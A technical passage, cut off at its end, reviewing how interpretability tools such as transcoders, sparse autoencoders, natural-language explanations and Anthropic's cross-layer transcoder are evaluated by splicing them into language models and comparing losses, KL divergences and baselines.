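The argument for adding a skip connection concerns rank, the number of independent directions in a linear map's output. For inputs close to one another, an MLP acts roughly like a linear map of high rank, while a transcoder with 32 active features acts like one of rank 32 at most. If part of what the MLP does is the same linear transformation on every token, the transcoder would have to use some of its sparse features' capacity to approximate it. With a skip connection, that capacity isn't needed because the connection computes the linear part.

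Paulo and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 features, with 32, 64 or 128 active per token. At every size, the skip transcoders increased the loss less and had a higher average interpretability score than the other two kinds. The table shows how much the loss increased, measured on half a million tokens, when they patched each kind into its model.

| Model | Dictionary size | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
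|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder with 64 active features did worse than the one with 32, although more active features should help. This suggests that differences of a few tenths of a percentage point may partly reflect how well a particular training run went. The skip transcoder's advantage over the SAE is more convincing because it appears in every row, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopts skip transcoders partly because of that advantage.

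The skip connection lowers the loss, but it adds a dense term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, that contributes to every token and that no feature describes. A good splice score therefore reflects both the features and the skip connection, so someone who studies only the features misses part of the computation. Paulo and colleagues leave analyzing the skip term to future work.

The table also has no ablated run for comparison. At the four layers of Gemma 2 2B that the paper details, the SAEs explained only 17% to 22% of the variance in the MLP outputs, yet they raised the loss by just 1% to 2%. Perhaps these layers matter little to the model's predictions.

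### Replacing the features with sentences

A transcoder makes an MLP easier to interpret only if people can say what its features mean. Researchers usually have a language model write a short description of each feature, then test the descriptions one at a time. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested them all together in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* by using the descriptions in place of the transcoder inside the network.

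Paulo and Belrose trained a skip transcoder on the MLP at the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. The transcoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on any token. For each feature, a language model read passages that activate it and summarized the pattern in one sentence. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the transcoder's encoder, which computes which features are active, with Llama 3 Instruct 8B, an open model from Meta. For each feature, Llama received the one-sentence explanation and a passage with the last token marked, and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly that token matched the explanation. They told Llama in the prompt that most tokens should have no relation to the feature. They then averaged all ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each, instead of taking the most likely one.

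After a calibration step described below, they kept the 32 largest predictions and set the rest to zero. Writing $\tilde{a}$ for the vector of calibrated predictions, the output that goes into the residual stream is

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(\tilde{a}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The decoder, the skip connection and the constant are unchanged. Only which features are active, and how strongly, now depends on the English sentences.

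Simulating this one layer takes 32,768 separate predictions per token. To limit the total, the researchers simulated only the last token of each of the 10,000 test passages, which still took about 327 million predictions. Because earlier tokens weren't simulated, errors there couldn't affect the result, which makes this test easier than simulating the layer for a whole text.

### No better than zero

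Pythia-160M had a loss of 3.19 nats on these passages. Replacing the MLP with the transcoder, using its true activations, raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on about 25% of the data. This estimate is rough because the loss on these passages doesn't fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next. When activations simulated from the written explanations replaced the true ones for all 32,768 features, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on only 10% to 15% of the data. Setting the MLP's output to zero raised the loss by about the same amount. Paulo and Belrose call these last two increases statistically similar in their summary, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the increase from the explanations as slightly smaller.

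They also used the explanations for only some of the features and kept the true activations for the rest. When they started with the features that had the best interpretability scores, the damage was close to that of switching the same features off, whatever fraction they replaced. When they chose features at random, using the explanations did more damage than switching the features off.

A few passages had enormous changes in loss, so Paulo and Belrose report the median absolute change per passage. This counts a fall in loss the same as a rise, so it measures how much a splice disturbs the predictions but not whether it improves them. The rewritten model and the zeroed one could have the same median and still differ in average loss, especially if one has much higher loss on its worst passages.

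The comparison with zeroing the MLP's output matters more here than it did for GPT-4's autoencoder. Zeroing is so destructive that any real explanation ought to do better. It requires no knowledge of what the MLP does and ignores the text. If 32,768 written explanations preserve the model's behaviour no better than zeroing does, they have shown no explanatory value at this layer, however plausible each one seems. Doing better than zeroing would have proved much less, because a replacement could do so by supplying a reasonable constant, as the nearly inactive SAEs in Gemma-7B did.

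Mean ablation sets a higher minimum for this reason, and researchers had already used it for single neurons. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) replaces a neuron's activation with the values predicted from an explanation and computes

$$1 - \frac{\sum |L_{\text{simulated}} - L_{\text{original}}|}{\sum |L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{original}}|},$$

where each $L$ is the loss on one input. An explanation scores 0 if its predictions disturb the model as much as the neuron's average activation would. The formula adapts one that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023.

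The zero baseline in the Pythia experiment is slightly ambiguous. The paper sometimes describes it as switching off part of the transcoder and sometimes as replacing the whole MLP output with the zero vector. These differ for a skip transcoder, which still outputs $W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$ when every feature is off. If the baseline kept those terms, the comparison isolates what the explanations contribute. If it removed them, the rewritten layer had an advantage that didn't come from the explanations, and matching the zero baseline is an even weaker result.

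The explanations may still be true, because the test also depends on the model that applies them and on the calibration. A better simulator might make more accurate predictions from the same explanations. An explanation can also be accurate about when a feature is strongly active but too loose to predict its activity on ordinary text. Paulo and Belrose think this looseness is the main problem.

### How false activations do the damage

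With 32 of 32,768 features active on each token, the average feature is active on about one token in a thousand. A simulator therefore has to be right about inactive features almost every time. Its specificity is the share of inactive features it correctly leaves off, and its sensitivity is the share of active features it correctly turns on. At a specificity of 99%, it would turn on over 300 features that should be off, about ten times the number that are active. Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of around 80%, which means about 6,500 false activations per token.

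The usual tests of explanations don't reveal this problem. In detection scoring, a language model uses an explanation to predict which passages activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose scored explanations on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would classify 80% of this balanced set correctly. On running text, where roughly one token in a thousand activates the feature, more than 99% of the same model's positive predictions would be wrong. In the comparison of skip transcoders above, the explanations for a transcoder of this size and sparsity had an average detection score of 81%.

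False activations are worse than missing ones because each adds a vector to the residual stream that doesn't belong there. A simplified case shows how much accuracy is necessary to beat zero. Suppose that 32 features are truly active, all with strength $a$, and that every feature writes a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Switching all the features off gives a squared error of $32a^2$. A simulation with $h$ correct activations and $f$ false ones, all at strength $a$, gives

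$$(32 - h + f)\,a^2.$$

This is lower only if $h$ is greater than $f$, so more than half of the simulator's activations have to be right. If the simulator fills all 32 places and gets 10 right, the error is $44a^2$, which is worse than leaving everything off. A correct feature at twice its true strength also adds an error of $a^2$, the same as leaving it out.

Keeping only the 32 largest predictions limits the number of false activations, but if thousands of wrong features get high ratings, they will fill most of the 32 places. Llama's raw ratings also produced strong activations several orders of magnitude too often. When Paulo and Belrose spliced in these uncalibrated predictions, the model performed as though it had barely been trained, and simulating only 20% of the features still degraded it too much.

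### Calibrating the predictions

Their main correction was quantile normalisation. For each feature separately, they transformed Llama's predictions to have the same distribution as the feature's true activations, while preserving the predictions' order. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, roughly the top thousandth of predictions get a positive value and the rest become zero.

This removed many of the false activations and brought the loss down to about the level of zero ablation. It also set many correct activations to zero, so specificity rose but sensitivity fell. Calibration can fix how often the simulator turns a feature on, but it can't move a wrong prediction below a right one, which would take a better explanation or a better simulator.

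The correction also needs a lot of data. Measuring the true activations takes little compute, so Paulo and Belrose used 10 million tokens for them, but they had only 10,000 predictions per feature. For an average feature, the cut-off between active and inactive depends on about ten of those predictions. With 1,000 predictions it depends on about one, and the loss was much worse.

One variant did beat zero ablation. The researchers matched its predictions to the true activations on the test passages, rather than to those on the 10 million tokens. They expect that 100,000 predictions per feature would bring the ordinary method close to this result, though they couldn't afford to check. But the variant uses information from the true test activations. If a feature never activates on the test passages, the transformation sets all of its predictions to zero, regardless of its explanation. Some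 of the improvement may therefore not come from the explanations. Repeating the run with the explanations shuffled among features would show how much.

For future work, Paulo and Belrose suggest writing explanations from pairs of very similar features, so that the sentences bring out what distinguishes them.

### The same test with SAEs

Paulo and Belrose repeated the experiment with an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer, trained the same way but without a skip connection. Even with its true activations, the SAE raised the loss to roughly that of a checkpoint trained on 10% of the data. Replacing its encoder with explanations again did about as much damage as zeroing. This is a worse result than it was for the transcoder because, as the Gemma results showed, removing information from the residual stream usually does far more damage than removing one MLP's output.

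A related study by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, separates the errors in a larger case. It used an SAE at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features, about 50 of which are active at a time. The researchers first tested how many of the active features the model needs. Keeping only the strongest 20% gave a KL divergence from the original model of the same order of magnitude as keeping them all. When they chose features at random, they had to keep most of them to get a similar result. Identifying only the strongest features would therefore give much of the benefit of identifying every active one.

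Llama 3.1 8B, working from the explanations, found 42% of the active features and correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive ones. That still left 13,000 false activations against about 50 real ones, and the researchers estimate that the rejection rate would need to be 99.9% to 99.99%. When they counted only predictions Llama made with more than 99.9% confidence, about 170 features remained, and these almost never included one that was really active.

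They tried several ways of finding more of the active features:

| Method | Share of active features found |
|---|---|
| Explanations written from the strongest activations only | 34% |
| Explanations written from activations of all strengths | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B in place of the 8B model | 44% |
| 8B model fine-tuned for the task | 28% |
| 8B model also given each explanation's detection score | 57% |
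| 8B model also given each explanation's fuzzing score | 58% |

The fuzzing score is another automatic rating of how well an explanation fits its feature. Giving the simulator a score helped much more than using a model almost nine times the size, presumably because the simulator could discount weak explanations. Fine-tuning made the model better at rejecting inactive features but worse at finding active ones. Every method the researchers tried was poor at predicting how strongly a feature was active, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.21.

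The study also reports KL divergences for splices based on these predictions, but under much easier conditions than the Pythia test. The simulator considered only features that were truly active, so false activations were impossible, and the researchers supplied the correct strengths. Even so, the KL divergence could exceed 10 nats when the simulator missed some of the strongest features.

### Text written for each activation

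More recent methods write a new explanation for each vector instead of using a fixed list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. The rebuilt vectors explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the residual streams of three Claude models.

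That result is far better than the Pythia experiment would suggest, but the task is easier. The first model is given the vector that the second has to rebuild, so the text only has to carry information from one to the other. Paulo and Belrose had to use their sentences to predict a layer's output on new text, without access to the layer's activations. A text written for one vector could let another model rebuild it without explaining how the network produced it.

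A written explanation can score well even if it is false. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, explained variance compares vectors and doesn't measure whether the claims are correct. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two such autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One was trained in the normal way, starting from descriptions of text written by Claude, and the other started from descriptions that Claude had been asked to make false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although over 99% of the second one's claims about the text were wrong. Most of the first one's claims were wrong too. One likely reason the scores were so close is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which was about the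 last token, explained 67%.

Descriptions can lose useful content as reconstruction improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions named a plausible method for a mathematics problem and whether they revealed the period when a book was written. Both scores rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving.

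In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao tests a natural language transcoder, which describes in words the total change that all 24 blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B make to the residual stream, then rebuilds that change from the description. On 5,000 held-out examples, the final version had a KL divergence of 2.22 nats from the original model and chose the same top token 29.5% of the time, compared with 5.57 nats and 11.9% at an earlier stage of training. Guessing common tokens would produce some agreement, and Hao reports no run with the change set to zero, so it's unclear how much of the 29.5% is due to the descriptions.

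Hao also checked 100 of the descriptions by hand, judging whether each gave a plausible account of what comes next and whether it was right about which tokens the network had made more or less likely. Of the descriptions, 20 of the 48 plausible ones and 28 of the 52 implausible ones were right about the tokens.

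## Reconstruction errors compared with random errors of the same size

A splice can raise the KL because the approximation's error is large, or because a smaller error points in a direction that the later layers are sensitive to. The identity run can't separate these causes because it has no error, and zero ablation can't because its error is usually far larger than the approximation's. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) added a third reference run, with a random error of the same size as the SAE's. Comparing the KL from the two errors shows whether the SAE's error is unusually harmful for its size.

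### The 2024 experiment

For an activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the size of the error is $\varepsilon = \|\hat{x} - x\|$. Gurnee drew a random direction $u$ of length 1, with every direction equally likely, and compared splicing in $\hat{x}$ with splicing in

$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \varepsilon u.$$

The reconstruction and the randomly perturbed activation both lie at distance $\varepsilon$ from the true activation, so they have the same squared error. Any systematic difference in KL must come from the direction of the error.

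The SAEs covered the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 Small and had 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. Gurnee replaced one layer at a time, at every token position, over 2 million tokens in sequences of 128. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions gave a KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random vectors did and raised the loss two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the difference wasn't due to a few extreme tokens.

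The gap was much smaller for SAEs on attention outputs, at 0.9 to 1.7 times. A commenter tested the MLP and attention outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, using random vectors matched on angle instead of distance. The result reversed in one case, at GPT-2's first attention layer, where the random vectors gave a KL of about 2.6 and the SAE gave 0.46.

Results also varied from token to token. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared each reconstruction with 500 random errors. Some reconstructions did about as much harm as the average random error, while others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between the two at one layer tended to have a large gap at others, but the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the squared error might not make them more faithful.

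### Shrinkage and other explanations

Gurnee's controls rule out uniform shrinkage, which makes reconstructions systematically too short, as the explanation for their higher KL. When Gurnee kept the true activation's direction but gave it the reconstruction's length, the KL was almost zero, because GPT-2's normalisation steps remove most of the effect of a change in length. Stretching the reconstruction to the correct length raised the KL slightly, since it also increased the squared error. However, a commenter pointed out that the sparsity penalty might also shrink some features more than others, which would change the reconstruction's direction.

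Errors at different positions might also reinforce one another in the SAE run, while independently drawn random errors would not. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only token 32 in 16,000 contexts and measured the KL divergence at that token and the ones after it. Every KL was lower than when multiple tokens were replaced, but at token 32 the SAE reconstruction still produced more than twice the KL of the random vector. The same was true at the next token, except in the last layer.

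Gurnee left several other explanations untested. The sparsity penalty may cause an SAE to drop features that are active on most tokens. For example, GPT-2 Small's position information occupies about 20 dimensions, so an SAE would need about 20 active features just to reproduce a token's position. Leaving out some of these features may disturb the predictions more than adding a little noise to all of them. The SAEs may also have needed more training, or some of the model's features may not be linear.

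One commenter thought the result might even be a good sign. If the later layers read the stream along particular feature directions and filter out small disturbances, a random error would have little effect, because it hardly changes any single reading. An SAE that has learned the right directions but gets a few activations slightly wrong would have more effect, because its whole error falls on those few readings. Gurnee replied that if this were true, nearly every reconstruction should be much worse than the random errors, but many were about average.

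### A fairer random error

Random directions may simply be too easy a comparison. For a small error $e$, the KL is approximately

$$\text{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i e_i^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $e_i$ is the error along the $i$-th of $d$ suitably chosen perpendicular directions, and $s_i$ is how sensitive the output is to that direction. A random error spreads its squared length evenly, so each $e_i^2$ averages $\varepsilon^2/d$, and the expected KL depends on the average sensitivity over all directions, including any that the network ignores.

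Gurnee raised this possibility with the example of a 1,000-dimensional space in which activations occupy only 500 dimensions and the model mostly ignores the rest. Half of a random error's squared length then falls in dimensions that have little effect on the output. If the model is equally sensitive to each of the 500 useful dimensions, an error confined to them gives twice the KL of a random error of the same size. If the model used only a quarter of the dimensions, the ratio would be four. The gap in GPT-2 could therefore arise without any flaw specific to SAEs.

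Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with random errors that look more like differences between activations. They drew two vectors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as GPT-2 Small's activations, and spliced in

$$x + \varepsilon\,\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\|x_1 - x_2\|}.$$

In a second version, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were real activations from elsewhere in the data. If activations are sums of features, as SAEs assume, the difference between two activations is also a mixture of features.

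Heimersheim and Mendel earlier used the direction from the original activation towards another one, $x_1 - x$. Moving in this direction removes part of the original activation as well as adding something new, and Lee and Heimersheim found that it changes the output more than moving along $x_1 - x_2$ does. Using it as the baseline would therefore make the SAE's errors look less harmful by comparison.

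Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap when they used errors in purely random directions. The KL was generally much closer to the SAE's with either of the new baselines, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Results at other layers differed considerably, which Lee and Heimersheim do not explain.

Gurnee's measurement is correct, but "pathological" is probably too strong a word for SAE errors. GPT-2 is more sensitive to an SAE's error than to featureless noise of the same size, and about as sensitive to it as to a random mixture of features. That is still a reason not to dismiss the error as noise. If an SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, that 10% may matter about as much as any other mixture of features that size.

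The ratio between two errors can also change with their size. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, pushed activations at layer 1 of GPT-2 Small away from their true values in steps of 0.5. At first the final layer barely changed, and then it changed abruptly. The steepest change came after 41 steps on average when they pushed towards another real activation, and after 52 when they pushed towards a random point with matching mean and covariance. Two errors can therefore look equally harmless while both are small and very different once one of them has passed its threshold. (Both directions subtract the original activation, so Lee and Heimersheim's objection applies to the difference between 41 and 52.)

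### What the errors contain

SAE errors also differ from random errors in that much of the error is a linear function of the activation. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on 97,000 more. The regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the error and, depending on the SAE, 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector. Shrinkage, the tendency of reconstructions to be too short, accounts for only part of this. If shrinkage were the whole explanation, the predicted errors would point almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

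They then split each error into the linearly predictable part and the remainder. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they added each part separately to the SAE's reconstruction and spliced the result into the model. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more benefit from the linear part. They used no random baseline, so this doesn't test Gurnee's ratio, but it is evidence against the idea that one part causes most of the increase in loss.

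At the middle layers, with L0 held fixed, the linear part of the error shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. Wider SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as narrower ones. If the trend continues, widening the SAEs alone won't remove the nonlinear error.

Errors can also carry information that a later SAE can represent. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a circuit in Gemma 2 2B that makes a verb agree with its subject across an intervening clause. Deleting the SAE errors from the circuit destroyed its performance, but restoring a narrow group of SAE features in the middle-to-late layers completely repaired it. The researchers suggest that the errors may contain features that the model is still building over several layers.

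### Whether every probability matters

Gurnee also argued that KL divergence is a better measure than loss recovered, because a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probability of every token, not just that of the correct one.

A commenter on Gurnee's post wasn't sure that SAEs should match the original model's output distribution so closely, because some of the differences may be random noise that an explanation is better off ignoring. If the spliced model gives the correct token a much lower probability than the original model does, the SAE has probably lost something worth explaining. A change in the probabilities of incorrect tokens is weaker evidence of that. The commenter was torn, though, because people may also want to explain why a model is confidently wrong, and a splice can change how it is wrong.

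One person replied in defense of KL, calling it a reasonable compromise because it mostly ignores tokens to which the original model gave low probability. For example, if the spliced model divides a token's probability by ten, that token adds 1.15 nats to the KL when its original probability was 0.5, but only 0.002 nats when it was 0.001. The same person called for good baselines to establish how much KL is just noise.

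Gurnee's result was similar on both measures. The choice of measure matters more when researchers use one to train an approximation, because training on loss rewards the approximation for correcting mistakes by the original network that researchers may want to understand.

### Training SAEs on the KL

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs directly on the KL. They ran the SAE's output through the rest of the model during training, kept the model's own weights fixed and minimised

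$$\text{KL} + \phi\,\|f(x)\|_1,$$

where $f(x)$ holds the feature activations and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Nothing in this objective requires the SAE to reconstruct the activation.

On the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, these end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45% of the loss increase caused by ordinary SAEs with the same L0, for L0 values between 50 and 300. Braun and colleagues also trained a version to match the original activations at all later layers as well as the output. The table compares three SAEs with similar loss increases. Relative length is the average length of the reconstruction divided by that of the true activation, excluding the first token.

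| SAE at layer 6 | L0 | Features in use | Loss increase | Relative length | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 11 h 24 min |

Across the three layers tested, end-to-end training took roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training. Giving the ordinary SAEs more features or twice as much training text didn't noticeably improve them, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain the end-to-end SAEs' advantage.

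Ordinary SAEs can use capacity on directions that have little effect on the network's output, such as one in the residual stream at layer 10. Activations vary most along this direction, so squared error weights it heavily. But when Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along it with one from another text, at every position except the first, the KL divergence was only 0.01. The ordinary SAE reproduced the direction accurately and had a cluster of 593 features pointing away from it. The end-to-end SAE trained to match later layers reproduced it poorly and had only two features in that region.

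*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, describes a related problem in which explained variance in the middle layers can improve with scale simply because the activations vary more, even as splicing in the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour less well.

When an SAE has been trained to lower the KL, however, a low KL is weaker evidence that it represents what the model computes. With the plain end-to-end SAE, later-layer activations were much further from the original model's than with the ordinary SAE, and end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different features. Training the SAE to match the original's later-layer activations as well largely fixed both problems. A low KL can also depend on how the replacement gets its inputs, as Goodfire found with transcoders trained end to end on its four-layer model.

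Lee and Heimersheim moved activations increasing distances along each SAE's error direction. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence rose much as it did for their covariance-matched random errors, but for end-to-end SAEs it stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose sharply. That distance is large, since two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. End-to-end training had therefore produced large reconstruction errors that changed the output little.

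They had also expected the features of end-to-end SAEs to influence the model's predictions more, but pushing activations along those features had no more effect than pushing them along the features of ordinary SAEs. They suggest that the end-to-end features may be spread more evenly over all directions, including directions that matter little. Comparing SAEs at similar L0 may also be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active features.

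Most of the benefit is available more cheaply. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B on squared error and added the KL only for the last 25 million tokens. Keeping the squared error stops the reconstructions from drifting. The combined loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right),$$

with $\alpha$ reset for each batch so that the two terms are equal. This cut the loss increase by 20% to 50% and usually matched full end-to-end training in about half the time, though it did worse with only 20 active features. The saving can be much larger when researchers train several SAEs at once. Ordinary SAEs can share one set of saved activations, and collecting those activations doesn't require running the later layers. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training could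 need up to 48 times as much computation for this part of the work.

Several other corrections, such as small adapters added to the language model, gave similar gains, but combining them helped little more. A very small adapter on the SAE captured more than half the benefit. Karvonen concludes that training on squared error leaves a common source of error that is easy to correct. On SAEBench, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved at matching single features to known concepts and at changing one fact about a city without disturbing others, but got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

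## Every MLP replaced at once: Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder

To explain how a language model reached an answer, researchers usually have to follow the computation through many layers, so replacing a single MLP isn't enough. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced every MLP at once. They trained replacements for 18L, an 18-layer research model, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. With its best replacement, 18L chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts.

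### Features that write to many layers

If each MLP has its own transcoder, a concept that matters in ten layers may need a separate feature in each of them. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Its equations are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

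Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. For example, the approximation of the third MLP's output is the sum of what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write to layer 3.

Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together, minimising

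$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|w_i^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output, $w_i^{\ell}$ joins all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore gives the CLT less reason to shrink large activations than the penalty on their sum does.

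The CLTs for 18L, which has 17 MLPs because its first layer has none, ranged from 300,000 to 10 million features. The largest had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%, with 88 features active per token, or about five per layer. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

### How errors build up

The full replacement model swaps every MLP's output for the CLT's estimate of it, which sums the contributions of features at that layer and earlier layers. Attention runs as usual. During training, the CLT read only the original model's residual stream, but here it reads a stream that the replacements at earlier layers have changed.

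Let $\delta^{\ell}$ be the difference between the two streams when they reach the MLP at layer $\ell$. Leaving attention aside, the difference after that layer is

$$\delta^{\ell+1} = \delta^{\ell} + \left[\hat{y}^{\ell}_{\text{original inputs}} - y^{\ell}\right] + \left[\hat{y}^{\ell}_{\text{changed inputs}} - \hat{y}^{\ell}_{\text{original inputs}}\right].$$

The first bracket is the CLT's ordinary reconstruction error. The second is the extra error from feeding it a changed stream, which reconstruction scores computed on the original model's activations don't include. A small change can push a feature across its threshold, and in a CLT that feature then writes the wrong vector to the MLP outputs at its own layer and every later layer. A changed stream can also alter which earlier tokens the model attends to, which adds further error.

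Suppose each of the 17 replacements adds a new error of length 1. The total error has length 4.1 if the errors are all at right angles to each other, and 17 if they all point the same way. If they point the same way and each layer also enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the total is about 40. Real layers may dampen some errors instead, so we can only find the total by running the whole model.

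### Half of the top tokens

Ameisen and colleagues drew short passages at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. They kept only prompts for which 18L predicted the next token correctly but gave it a probability below 80%. The 10-million-feature CLT reached 50% top-1 agreement on these prompts. They plot top-1 agreement and KL divergence for CLTs with 300,000, 1 million, 3 million and 10 million features, but give a number only for the largest CLT's agreement. Agreement rose with size, and CLTs agreed with 18L more often than per-layer transcoders did.

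That comparison counts features across all layers, but a CLT feature has more parameters because it writes to several layers. For a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features, or about nine times as many for 18L. With equal training compute, the researchers found CLTs better on some measures and about as good on others.

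The researchers also compared both kinds of transcoder with thresholded neurons, a baseline that keeps the model's own neurons but sets every activation below a threshold to zero. A very low threshold gives almost the identity run, and a very high one amounts to zeroing every MLP. The baseline can therefore reach almost any level of agreement, but high agreement requires keeping weak activations, which are harder to interpret than strong ones. The researchers therefore mark the threshold at which neurons become about as interpretable as transcoder features. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and automatic ratings of interpretability.

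18L is right on every test prompt, so the replacement model agrees with it exactly when the replacement is right. The 50% agreement is therefore also the replacement's accuracy on these prompts. A control like Stanton and colleagues' would help show how much of the agreement comes from copying 18L rather than from knowing the answer.

The 80% limit makes the test harder by removing predictable tokens. But the filter also removes tokens that 18L gets wrong, which may make the test easier, since 18L's top choice on those tokens may have only a narrow lead. Agreement on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

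Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a CLT on GPT-2 Small, with 589,824 features and an L0 of 79. Goodfire calls this consistent with Anthropic's result, which was nine points lower. The two tests used different models and probably different prompts, so the gap doesn't mean Goodfire's CLT is better.

### An exact copy for one prompt

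A replacement model that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to why the original gave the answer it did. When they study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and save its attention patterns and the numbers by which it divides the residual stream when normalising it. They then run the CLT with these values frozen and, at every layer and token position, add back the error

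$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}.$$

The output at each layer becomes $\hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell} = y^{\ell}$, which is what the real MLP produced. Every layer therefore receives the correct input, so on that prompt the KL divergence is zero and the top token matches.

This would be true of any CLT, including one with random features. If every feature were switched off, the error terms would equal each MLP's entire output. Agreement between the local replacement model and the original is therefore no evidence that the CLT is accurate.

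In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in jumbled spelling. The local replacement model reproduces the refusal exactly, but on the jumbled words it consists almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Frozen attention can also hide the explanation. The model predicts "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The local model shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why the model attended to that word.

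Freezing these parts makes the interactions between features much simpler. The input to each feature, before JumpReLU is applied, is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error terms. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, it contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, where the weight $w_{s \to t}$ is fixed for that prompt. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt to the predicted token.

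### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error terms. To compute them, researchers take the absolute value of each contribution and divide it by the total that the receiving node gets, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of shares, the total influence of each node on every other is

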